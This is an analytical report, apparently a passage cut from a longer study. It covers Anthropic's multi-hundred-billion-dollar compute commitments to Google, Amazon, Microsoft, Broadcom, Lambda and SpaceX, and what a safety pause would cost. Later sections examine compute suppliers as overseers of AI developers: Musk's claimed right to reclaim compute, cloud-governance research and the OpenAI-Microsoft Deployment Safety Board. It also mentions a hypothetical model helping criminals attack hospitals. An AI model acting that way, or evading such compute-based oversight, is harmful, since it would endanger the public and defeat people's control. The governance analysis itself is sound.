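Two of Anthropic's three minimum payment commitments to cloud providers grew while it was preparing to go public. The table's September figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw, described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The October figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), and the November figures come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

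| Supplier | September draft | 26 October | 10 November | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | No change reported | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $47.2 billion, possibly up to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 |

Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft grew fastest. Anthropic first agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in November 2025, according to Republic World's *Microsoft, Nvidia Pledge Up to $15 Billion for Anthropic*. A year later the commitment had grown by more than half.

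Anthropic wrote in the draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Similar terms apply to Amazon. It is less clear when the suppliers measure the shortfall. CNA and Mint's *Explained* give a single total and end date for the Amazon contract and mention no yearly minimums. That suggests Amazon measures the shortfall over the whole term, but a contract can contain both a total and yearly minimums.

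The cost of a short pause would depend heavily on whether Amazon's minimum applies to each year or only to the total. Spread evenly, the minimum comes to $11 billion a year, or about $1.8 billion for two months. If only the total counts, Anthropic could leave its Amazon machines idle for two months in 2027 and make up the spending at any time before April 2036. If each year counts separately, Anthropic would owe up to $1.8 billion for the idle months, unless it had spent enough above the minimum during the rest of the year.

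A slowdown lasting several years would be expensive under either method. The three minimums average about $35 billion a year, and the Broadcom leases add about $32 billion a year while they last. Anthropic's total compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about $39 billion at an annual rate. If it froze its compute use at that level, it would soon be paying for a lot of unused capacity.

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals, including the cancellable one with SpaceX, will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. That was more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Judging by the third-quarter results, revenue has since risen to about $68 billion a year, which is still far below the cost of the deals.

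### Why the published totals differ

The totals in circulation come from documents of different dates, and they cover different things.

| Total | Document | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft | Deals with six partners | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | October filing | $417 billion of signed agreements, plus $125–150 billion of estimated TPU capacity | UA.News |
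| $782–807 billion | October filing | Every deal named in the filing, with minimums, ceilings and estimates added together | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Anthropic's own total | UA.News |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases | Observer |

The September total can be rebuilt from its parts. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft and the Broadcom leases add up to $413.7 billion. Adding SpaceX's ceiling, then $84.5 billion, and at least $20 billion for AMD gives $518.2 billion. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom commitments are 80% of that, which matches the share Anthropic called non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A later draft put the total at over $600 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which cites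 a Wall Street Journal report. That total included about $86 billion for smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda, enough to explain most of the increase.

Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so journalists calculated their own. MarketWatch's total was up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), which matches the top of Tom's Hardware's range. The lower total of $542–567 billion relies on a $417 billion figure that sources date differently. UA.News, relaying Fortune, dates it to the end of 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) dates it to early 2026 and gives only $54.6 billion of non-cancellable commitments at the end of 2025. The later date is more plausible because the Google and Amazon minimums did not begin until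 April and May.

Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) lists $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and about $245 billion of minimum obligations added afterwards. It warns that the filing's measures overlap, so adding them up could count the same money twice.

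The November total is the best guide to what Anthropic has signed, though it mixes firm and cancellable agreements. The named deals with stated sums come to about $646 billion, counting the SpaceX deal at its maximum value. The remaining $255 billion or so is presumably mostly for data-centre buildings and power, which would also explain why the payments continue until 2045.

### Large stakes, few votes

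Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October and had promised up to $15 billion more, Hindustan Times reports. Amazon's economic stake was roughly 9%. It also held $6.2 billion of convertible notes from 2023 and 2024, which could become 1.84 billion more shares. At $78 a share, the top of the price range Anthropic set in November, those shares would be worth about $144 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon for the whole decade.

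Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic for a stake of at least 6.6% and had committed another $20 billion. It also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, and any such purchase would reduce the funding it still had to provide. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia together pledged up to $15 billion in November 2025, in the same deal as the Azure purchase. For its listing, Anthropic arranged a further $26 billion share sale to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer.

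These investments give the suppliers very little formal control. Anthropic says on the cover of its registration statement that strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. Mint reports that Amazon has no board seat and no observer at board meetings. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Class N shares generally become voting shares if a supplier sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the trust and the co-founders would still be in control.

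The ownership caps offer weaker protection because each company can waive its own. The caps are 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon would have to waive its cap to convert all its notes, since they would add about 11% to the 9% it already holds. As long as the extra shares have no votes, the larger stake would entitle Amazon to more of the profits but give it hardly any more influence over Anthropic's decisions.

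The cloud providers' stakes in Anthropic also affect what they would want during a pause. Amazon's existing shares were worth about $90 billion at the valuation Anthropic sought in November. That gives Amazon a strong reason not to cripple the company by withdrawing its machines, and an equally strong reason to dislike any pause that would lower the share price. Amazon could complain about such a pause but could not vote out the directors who ordered it.

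### The clouds' power as suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more power over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders, because Anthropic needs more computing capacity than it can easily get. A minimum payment does not by itself entitle Anthropic to machines beyond those in the contract, and when it asks for more, each company can keep the machines for its own models. In the draft that Asianet Newsable describes, Anthropic wrote that the three companies increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it required. This statement is the best evidence that competition has already affected Anthropic's supply, but it is Anthropic's own account, and the general shortage of chips would have led to some refusals anyway.

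Much less is known about prices. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out the price of each group of chips in the exhibits. Anthropic warned investors in the September draft that suppliers might reduce, reprice or terminate its compute, which implies that at least some prices can change during a contract.

Suppliers will have another chance to raise prices when the contracts end in 2033 and 2036. Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Knowing this, a supplier could charge more for a renewal, unless the private contracts already fix the renewal terms.

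The suppliers' funding for Anthropic depends on its growth. According to Mint, Amazon will release its $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Google's remaining $20 billion depends on performance targets. Anthropic blacked out both the capacity levels and the revenue targets. If Anthropic slowed its training and took on less capacity, it could receive Amazon's money later or not at all. Amazon may also influence whether Anthropic reaches those levels, because it supplies some of the capacity.

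Anthropic could currently manage without these instalments. Observer reports that Anthropic expected about $84.6 billion from the listing and the share sale to partners, on top of its existing cash and credit. The conditions would matter more after a year or two of weak sales, when Anthropic would need the money and would be most likely to miss the revenue targets.

Anthropic also relies on its suppliers to reach customers. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. The cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Such sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate published in Business Standard.

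The cloud providers' share of sales may since have risen sharply. Sales through the three providers came to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's fees to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the whole increase went to the cloud providers, they kept about 35% of those sales. The real figure is lower because the fees also cover other partners, but Anthropic doesn't publish the split.

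Reselling Claude would help the cloud providers profit from a pause by Anthropic. Azure also offers models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, so if Anthropic held back a new Claude model, a business could switch to one of these without opening a new account. Anthropic warned in the filing that the cloud providers might favour their own models and have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". They could see which customers were likely to leave and what it would take to win them.

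### Several kinds of chip

Anthropic tries to reduce this dependence by using several kinds of chip. According to UA.News, its own software distributes work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier raised its prices or cut deliveries, Anthropic could move at least some work elsewhere.

Nvidia's processors help most, because Anthropic can rent them from many companies. Tom's Hardware notes that the contracts for Nvidia processors, except Microsoft's, are also the easiest for Anthropic to leave. AMD sells no frontier model, and its contract has no fixed dollar commitment. But AMD, too, agreed to invest in Anthropic, by buying up to $5 billion of its stock, and UA.News reports that some supplier funding depends on the installation of AMD's equipment.

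Just over half of the value of the named deals is for TPUs, which Google designs: the Google minimum, the Broadcom leases and the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031. Before the filing, the investment analysts 22V Research (2026) estimated that custom chips from Broadcom would make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing fleet by the end of the decade. Anthropic will then be buying from more companies than before, but most of its machines will use a competitor's technology.

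TPUs also carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's processors because fewer customers can use them, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune. If Anthropic's leases allowed it to sublet idle TPUs during a pause, Google would be one of the obvious takers.

### Direct leasing

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to lease chips itself and have other companies house and run them. Under the plan, Anthropic secures a building first and chooses the chips later. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic executives had discussed securing at least 10 gigawatts of capacity over several years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*.

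Anthropic can stop growing cheaply after it leases a building but before it orders the chips. 22V Research put recent deals for complete Nvidia systems from Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt a year, against $2 million for a building with a power connection. For one gigawatt, that is $16 billion a year against $2 billion. If Anthropic slowed down at that point, it would pay about an eighth as much for unused capacity as it would for complete systems, apart from any charges for electricity.

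Those charges could be substantial. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, with prices that rise every year. They include take-or-pay payments and require Anthropic to cover uncapped fuel costs. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of payments under another company's power contract. The chip leases last only five years, so Anthropic will still be paying for some of this electricity long after it has replaced the first chips.

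Anthropic has also needed Google's help to obtain its own buildings. The Decoder reports that Google guaranteed a data centre in Louisiana. CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* reports that in June 2026 the two companies were discussing a guarantee for Anthropic's lease payments on other sites. A landlord wants such a guarantee because a young company might stop paying its rent. A guarantor that had to pay the rent would probably want to use the building. If a long pause ruined Anthropic's finances, Google might end up with data centres designed for its own chips.

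### The Broadcom leases

The $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases are the clearest example of Anthropic accepting a firmer obligation in return for more secure supply. Neither side can cancel them except after a default, so Broadcom cannot leave for a customer that offers more. Broadcom also has no Claude competitor to favour. Direct leasing should also make it harder for a cloud company to interfere with Anthropic's work, though that depends on the contracts with the companies that run the data centres.

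In exchange, Anthropic has given up the right to return the chips if it needs fewer. Certain defaults could make a large part of the rent due at once, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Those defaults could also limit Anthropic's access to the $42 billion of notes that it can use to pay the rent, so it might have less credit available when that rent came due. In April 2026, Anthropic also had to place cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more.

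The notes let Anthropic pay for the chips later but increase the total cost, because Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. At the normal rate of 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years. At the 13% rate that applies if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, it would grow to about $1.47 billion. If Anthropic missed those conditions, Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of debt would buy shares worth about $1.18 billion. A pause in sales could trigger these harsher terms even if Anthropic had paid every bill on time.

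Broadcom would probably rather renegotiate than see Anthropic default, because it expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027, and its guarantee to the lenders behind the $63 billion chip deal could cost it about $43 billion. But it may not be free to renegotiate alone, because other companies also have money at risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes companies set up solely to borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The first of these deals, Big Sky, raised $35 billion. Lenders who expected rent from Anthropic would want a say in any change to the payments.

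Leasing from Broadcom makes Anthropic less vulnerable to a supplier that wants to stop its work, but makes it more expensive for Anthropic to stop by its own choice. The added expense matters more for Anthropic's promise to pause. The cloud providers have a reason to welcome a pause by Anthropic because they have their own models, so the obstacle would be the payments Anthropic still owed.

### The Lambda agreement

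Anthropic has agreements worth about $41.3 billion with Lambda, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, and either side can now terminate $34.9 billion of that. TNOnline reports that this right arose because Lambda missed a deadline to secure a lease on a building. By 10 November neither company had given notice, and Anthropic said it did not currently intend to terminate.

Lambda's difficulty may come from the number of companies involved. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia holds the lease on the data centre, in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8, a former bitcoin-mining company, is building it, and Lambda will fill it with chips bought from Nvidia. If this is the building in question, Lambda needs an agreement with Nvidia, its chip supplier and shareholder, before it can serve Anthropic. Hut 8 is also building a site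 nearby for Anthropic's TPUs, with financial guarantees from Google.

If Anthropic decided to slow down while this right lasted, it could drop the $34.9 billion commitment without showing that Lambda had committed a material breach. The saving would be less than 4% of its total commitments. Lambda can leave on the same ground, so Anthropic could also lose the capacity while it still wanted it.

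## Anthropic and SpaceX: a supplier that can leave at 90 days' notice

From early 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic will be able to end their contracts on 90 days' written notice, without showing that the other has broken the terms. None of the other large contracts that Anthropic has disclosed appears to let both sides leave so easily.

SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. It merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and now trains the Grok models. Musk is its chief executive and is expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes after its stock market listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). His posts on X are therefore good evidence of what SpaceX might do under a contract, although they don't change the contract itself.

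### How the terms became public

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site has more than 300 megawatts of power and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no price, length or exit terms. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic wanted the machines mainly for inference, or running finished models for its subscribers. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for paying customers. SpaceX could spare the building because it had moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

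SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus. According to the passage Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The headline figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the monthly fee multiplied over three years. By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2.

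Musk contradicted the three-year reading on 28 May. He wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years and described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight". NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) quotes the post, in which he also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". On 1 June he wrote that the deal might end or continue at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

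By 3 June, SpaceX had amended its prospectus. According to the new version, either side can give notice only "after the initial three-month period", and the capacity is about 325,000 GPUs across both sites.

SpaceX then stopped naming Anthropic in its filings. Its report for the second quarter, filed on 4 August, said that its cloud agreements in general could be terminated on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". Anthropic gave the next full description in the registration statement it published on 26 October. It had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October, and would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December 2026. The total could reach $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The 90-day exit can now be used only after firm periods that end in January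 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic kept these terms in its amendment of 10 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

### Whether the accounts fit together

The two prices are consistent because Anthropic bought more capacity between May and October, and the monthly fee rose to about two and a half times the original. The dates are harder to reconcile. The table shows when a company could have left according to each account. The first three rows count from 3 May, the signing date that Cape Fear Advisors gives.

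| Account | Notice possible from | Earliest end of service |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May | Signing | Early August 2026 |
| Musk's post, 28 May, read literally | End of October 2026 | End of January 2027 |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, 3 June | Early August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's filing, 26 October | January and March 2027 | April 2027 for one agreement, end of May to end of June for the other |

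Musk's account nearly matches the amended prospectus if his 180 days already included the notice period. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* supports this reading by adding three months to the 90 days' notice to reach a six-month minimum. Musk's wording puts the notice period after the 180 days, so if this reading is right, he described the lease loosely and counted the notice twice.

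The same explanation doesn't work for the first prospectus, because it mentioned no initial period. Either SpaceX left the period out by mistake or the companies changed the contract within two weeks. An omission seems more likely, since Musk was already describing a minimum term on 28 May. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* noted the gap at the time and calculated that a six-month deal would be worth at most $7.5 billion, against $45 billion for the full three years. The original wording was still misleading readers on 22 July, when Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* put Anthropic's firm commitment at about $3.8 billion, on the assumption that the notice period could start at signing.

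The October terms replaced the June ones, under which either company could have left in November 2026. Under the new terms, SpaceX must supply the machines, and Anthropic must pay for them, until at least April 2027. This delayed the exit that Musk had presented as SpaceX's own request by about five months for the first agreement and longer for the second. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want the delay because it was short of compute, and SpaceX got a much larger contract.

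Outside readers disagree by about a month on the earliest exit dates, because Anthropic gives the months in which the firm periods end but not the days. Cape Fear Advisors assume the start of each month and Infobae the end. The wording also leaves unclear whether a company may give notice during the firm period, so that the notice expires on the period's last day. If it may, SpaceX or Anthropic could already have given notice of a January exit. Infobae reported on 17 November that neither was known to have done so.

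It is also unclear when in 2029 the agreements end. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that, at $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would reach the $120.5 billion maximum between late July and early December of that year. If the agreements still end in May, as SpaceX stated in its prospectus, between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of the maximum could never come due.

Anthropic's firm commitment is much smaller than the deal's maximum value. If either company gave notice at the first opportunity after the firm periods, Anthropic would owe between $12 billion and $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, which is at most about 18% of the maximum. The range is wide because the split of the monthly fee between the two agreements is not public.

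### Who would lose more from a notice

Anthropic could not replace the SpaceX machines in 90 days, and the capacity it has ordered will arrive too late to help if SpaceX leaves early. Cape Fear Advisors list a first gigawatt of AMD capacity due in the first half of 2027 and about 401 megawatts from TeraWulf, a data-centre company, from late that year. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic could lose the first machines in April. It would then have to rent at short notice, as it did at great expense in the third quarter of 2026, or reduce service to its customers.

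Anthropic runs its compute as one pool, so if it lost the SpaceX machines that serve customers, it could also replace them with Google or Amazon chips used for training, which might slow a training run. SpaceX could therefore force something like a partial training slowdown on a competitor, whatever its reason for giving notice.

SpaceX would lose its largest customer. Its third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", up from 19.5% in the second quarter. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* says Bloomberg reported on 29 October, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Customer B was Anthropic. The size of the payments supports this. Customer B paid about $1.68 billion a month, between the June fee and the full October fee, as one would expect while SpaceX was still adding capacity.

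Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue will probably rise. If Anthropic had paid $3.1 billion a month in the third quarter and nothing else had changed, it would have supplied nearly half of SpaceX's revenue. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two customers together already supply more than half.

SpaceX has played down this dependence. In a letter to the SEC on 1 June, it wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or would serve its own models. SpaceX had a motive to say this, because it was explaining why it need not file the agreements. But later evidence is consistent with this claim. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in October that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. In November,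 Musk claimed that Google wanted to rent more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, but it too can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, which makes it less reliable as a replacement for Anthropic. If demand for compute fell, the notice clause would favour Anthropic, because SpaceX could lose both tenants within months of each other and still have to pay for the data centres. In a shortage, the clause would favour SpaceX, which could find another tenant quickly while Anthropic struggled to find other machines.

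A supplier in a strong position might use its notice right to raise the price. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX* reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested SpaceX could give notice and then charge two or three times as much. But doubling the fee would bring it to $6.2 billion a month, more than the roughly $5.7 billion a month Anthropic was earning from all its customers in the third quarter. Anthropic could pay that from its reserves for a while, but it would more likely keep only the machines it could not do without.

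Both companies may already be preparing to negotiate. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X on 11 November. According to the summary, Anthropic would not extend the SpaceX contract beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back but that he expected the opposite. Companies about to bargain over price would be likely to take these positions, so neither is strong evidence of what will happen.

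Musk gave SpaceX's own need for machines as the reason for the short term, but that need seems less pressing than it did in May. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and about 10 more in 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Udinmwen reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine while SpaceX rents machines to its rivals. That need could grow again if Grok became more competitive or if the expansion ran late.

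Anthropic's right to leave is more useful in a slowdown it expects to last than in a short safety pause. The notice period would cost about $9.3 billion at the full rate. If Anthropic stopped training for two months and gave notice on the first day, it would still have a month of payments left when the pause ended, and would then lose the machines. In a short pause, it would do better to keep the contract and use the machines to serve customers, which is mostly what it rents them for.

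### The right to reclaim the compute

When the deal became public in May, Musk wrote that he had agreed to it because he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff, learning how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and was impressed. He said SpaceX would sell compute to AI companies that took the right steps, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". The next day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). He presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

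The filed descriptions of the agreements do not mention the right to reclaim capacity that Musk described in his post. In its amended prospectus, SpaceX mentions termination on notice and adds that the structure would let it move the capacity to its own projects if needed. Anthropic's description covers the firm periods and the 90 days' notice. The agreements themselves are not public, so they could contain a clause on harm, or an acceptable use policy that SpaceX could enforce by ending the service. CoreWeave gave up that power in its contract with OpenAI. Musk's post is the only public evidence of a right to reclaim, and it does not add a term to the signed agreements.

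Once the firm periods end, SpaceX won't need a clause on harm to end the contract. To use such a clause, it would have to show what Claude had done, that this counted as harm under the contract, and perhaps that Anthropic had failed to put it right. Anthropic could dispute each point in court. SpaceX can instead end the contract on notice by sending a letter, and it told the SEC that either side could do this "without adverse contractual consequences". Whether it cited harm to humanity, a shortage of machines for Grok, or no reason at all, the legal result would be the same.

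This makes the right easy to misuse. If SpaceX gave notice the week after Anthropic had refused a request or released a model that beat Grok, outsiders could not tell whether safety had played any part, and Anthropic would have no stated accusation to rebut. The right might also influence Anthropic without being used, since a developer that knows it could lose a large share of its machines within three months has a reason to avoid annoying the supplier's owner. His views on Anthropic have shifted. IBTimes UK reports that he called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February, praised the company's staff in May, and was mocking its fears of superintelligence by the autumn. SpaceX kept expanding the contract anyway, which suggests that money has mattered more than his opinion of Claude so far.

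The notice right is also poorly suited to emergencies. SpaceX can't use it to cut off service before the firm periods end. After that, a model that was helping criminals attack hospitals could keep running in SpaceX's data centres for another 90 days, unless another clause allowed a faster stop. Anthropic could also run the same model on machines from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, so taking back the compute would reduce Anthropic's capacity but would not switch off a particular model.

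### The case for suppliers as overseers

Researchers had worked on a more orderly version of Musk's idea for years. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules.

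The argument starts from the fact that training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, and that a small number of companies own most of them. A regulator who wants to know about every very large training run can ask those companies instead of searching for every possible developer. Developers can't easily do without the chips, so a provider can also stop a training run in progress, whereas a government fine comes after the event.

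Heim and colleagues also argue that providers could do much of this without reading their customers' data. A provider already knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how heavily it uses them. From this, the provider can estimate how much computing a job has consumed and whether the job is training a model or running one. If the law required developers to report training runs above a certain size, the provider's records would help identify a developer that failed to report one.

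The United States began to build part of this system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that might enable malicious cyber activity. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In this scheme, a government decides what is forbidden and the provider supplies information or carries out an order. Musk's version leaves the standard, the evidence and the decision to the supplier. The case for the government scheme therefore lends little support to Musk's version, but it suggests that a better contract would contain a published rule, limited monitoring, and a right to suspend service only if someone other than the supplier finds a breach.

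### Why suppliers make poor judges

SpaceX's judgement about whether Claude was harmful would be suspect whichever way it came out. SpaceX may see danger too readily because it trains Grok, a competitor to Claude, but it also gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic, which may lead it to recognise danger too late.

Suppliers also can't see enough to judge whether a model is dangerous. The size of a training run is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, and a supplier could not tell from chip usage whether a developer was training a better coding assistant or a model that can help design a pathogen. Developers find dangerous abilities mainly by testing the model, which the supplier has no general right to do. SpaceX notes in its prospectus that Anthropic keeps the rights in its content, models and data. Anthropic also spreads its work over several suppliers, so each sees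 only part of it. A supplier acting alone could not combine all their records, as a regulator could.

Later research has looked for ways to learn more without exposing trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) examines security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and arrangements that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It concludes that such methods could eventually let governments check compliance with rules on large AI projects, but warns that much of the technology still has to be built and tested, and that it needs safeguards against abuse. A supplier therefore could not simply adopt such a system in 2027.

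Even a supplier with good evidence and honest motives would need a fair procedure, and commercial contracts seldom provide one. In January 2021, for example, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend its cloud service the next day because Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, arguing that it was entitled to 30 days to fix any breach and that Amazon was favouring Twitter, another customer. Parler had been offline for more than a week when Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that Parler was unlikely to win its contract claim because the agreement let Amazon suspend or terminate service immediately in such a case.

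Amazon could read the posts, which were public. Microsoft had much less evidence in 2025, when journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud. Microsoft said it reviewed its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because the unit had breached Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians, but it continued other work for the Israeli military. Microsoft enforced its rule only because people outside the company had supplied the evidence. The Guardian's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article, before the cut-off. An AI developer with several suppliers could also move its work before a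 supplier cut it off.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to deal with some of these problems by reviewing models together. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's compute, invested in the company and sold its models. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023) describes a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Their staff then prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, including results from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

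This arrangement gave the supplier a settled procedure, a decision shared with the developer, and access to test results, all of which SpaceX appears to lack. But it was narrower, because it covered the release of models and did not obviously give Microsoft a say over training. Its main weakness was that both members wanted to sell the product.

*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reports a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model in those tests, then confirmed it after the article appeared. OpenAI's own directors had trouble finding out what the board had approved. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told them in late 2022 that the board had approved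 three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

SpaceX and Anthropic would find it harder to set up such a board. Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's models, whereas SpaceX sells a competing one, so Anthropic would have to show its unreleased work to a rival. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has instead given six employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its internal tools and systems, though it may redact specified confidential information. METR does not sell a rival to Claude, and it can see far more of Anthropic's work than a compute supplier can. But it supplies no compute that it could withdraw if it found something alarming, so any decision to stop would still rest with Anthropic or a government.

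## Oracle, CoreWeave and their lenders: suppliers that depend on OpenAI's payments

Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply computing power to OpenAI, have both borrowed heavily to build data centres. Unlike SpaceX, neither has a frontier model of its own to train on machines that a customer gives up. If OpenAI paid them less, they would have to find another customer or cover the loss themselves. If they could do neither, their banks, bondholders and landlords would lose money.

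Like Broadcom with Anthropic, Oracle and CoreWeave might prefer to give OpenAI easier terms than lose it as a customer, but their lenders might object. CoreWeave has arranged a loan based on one of OpenAI's orders.

### The $300 billion agreement

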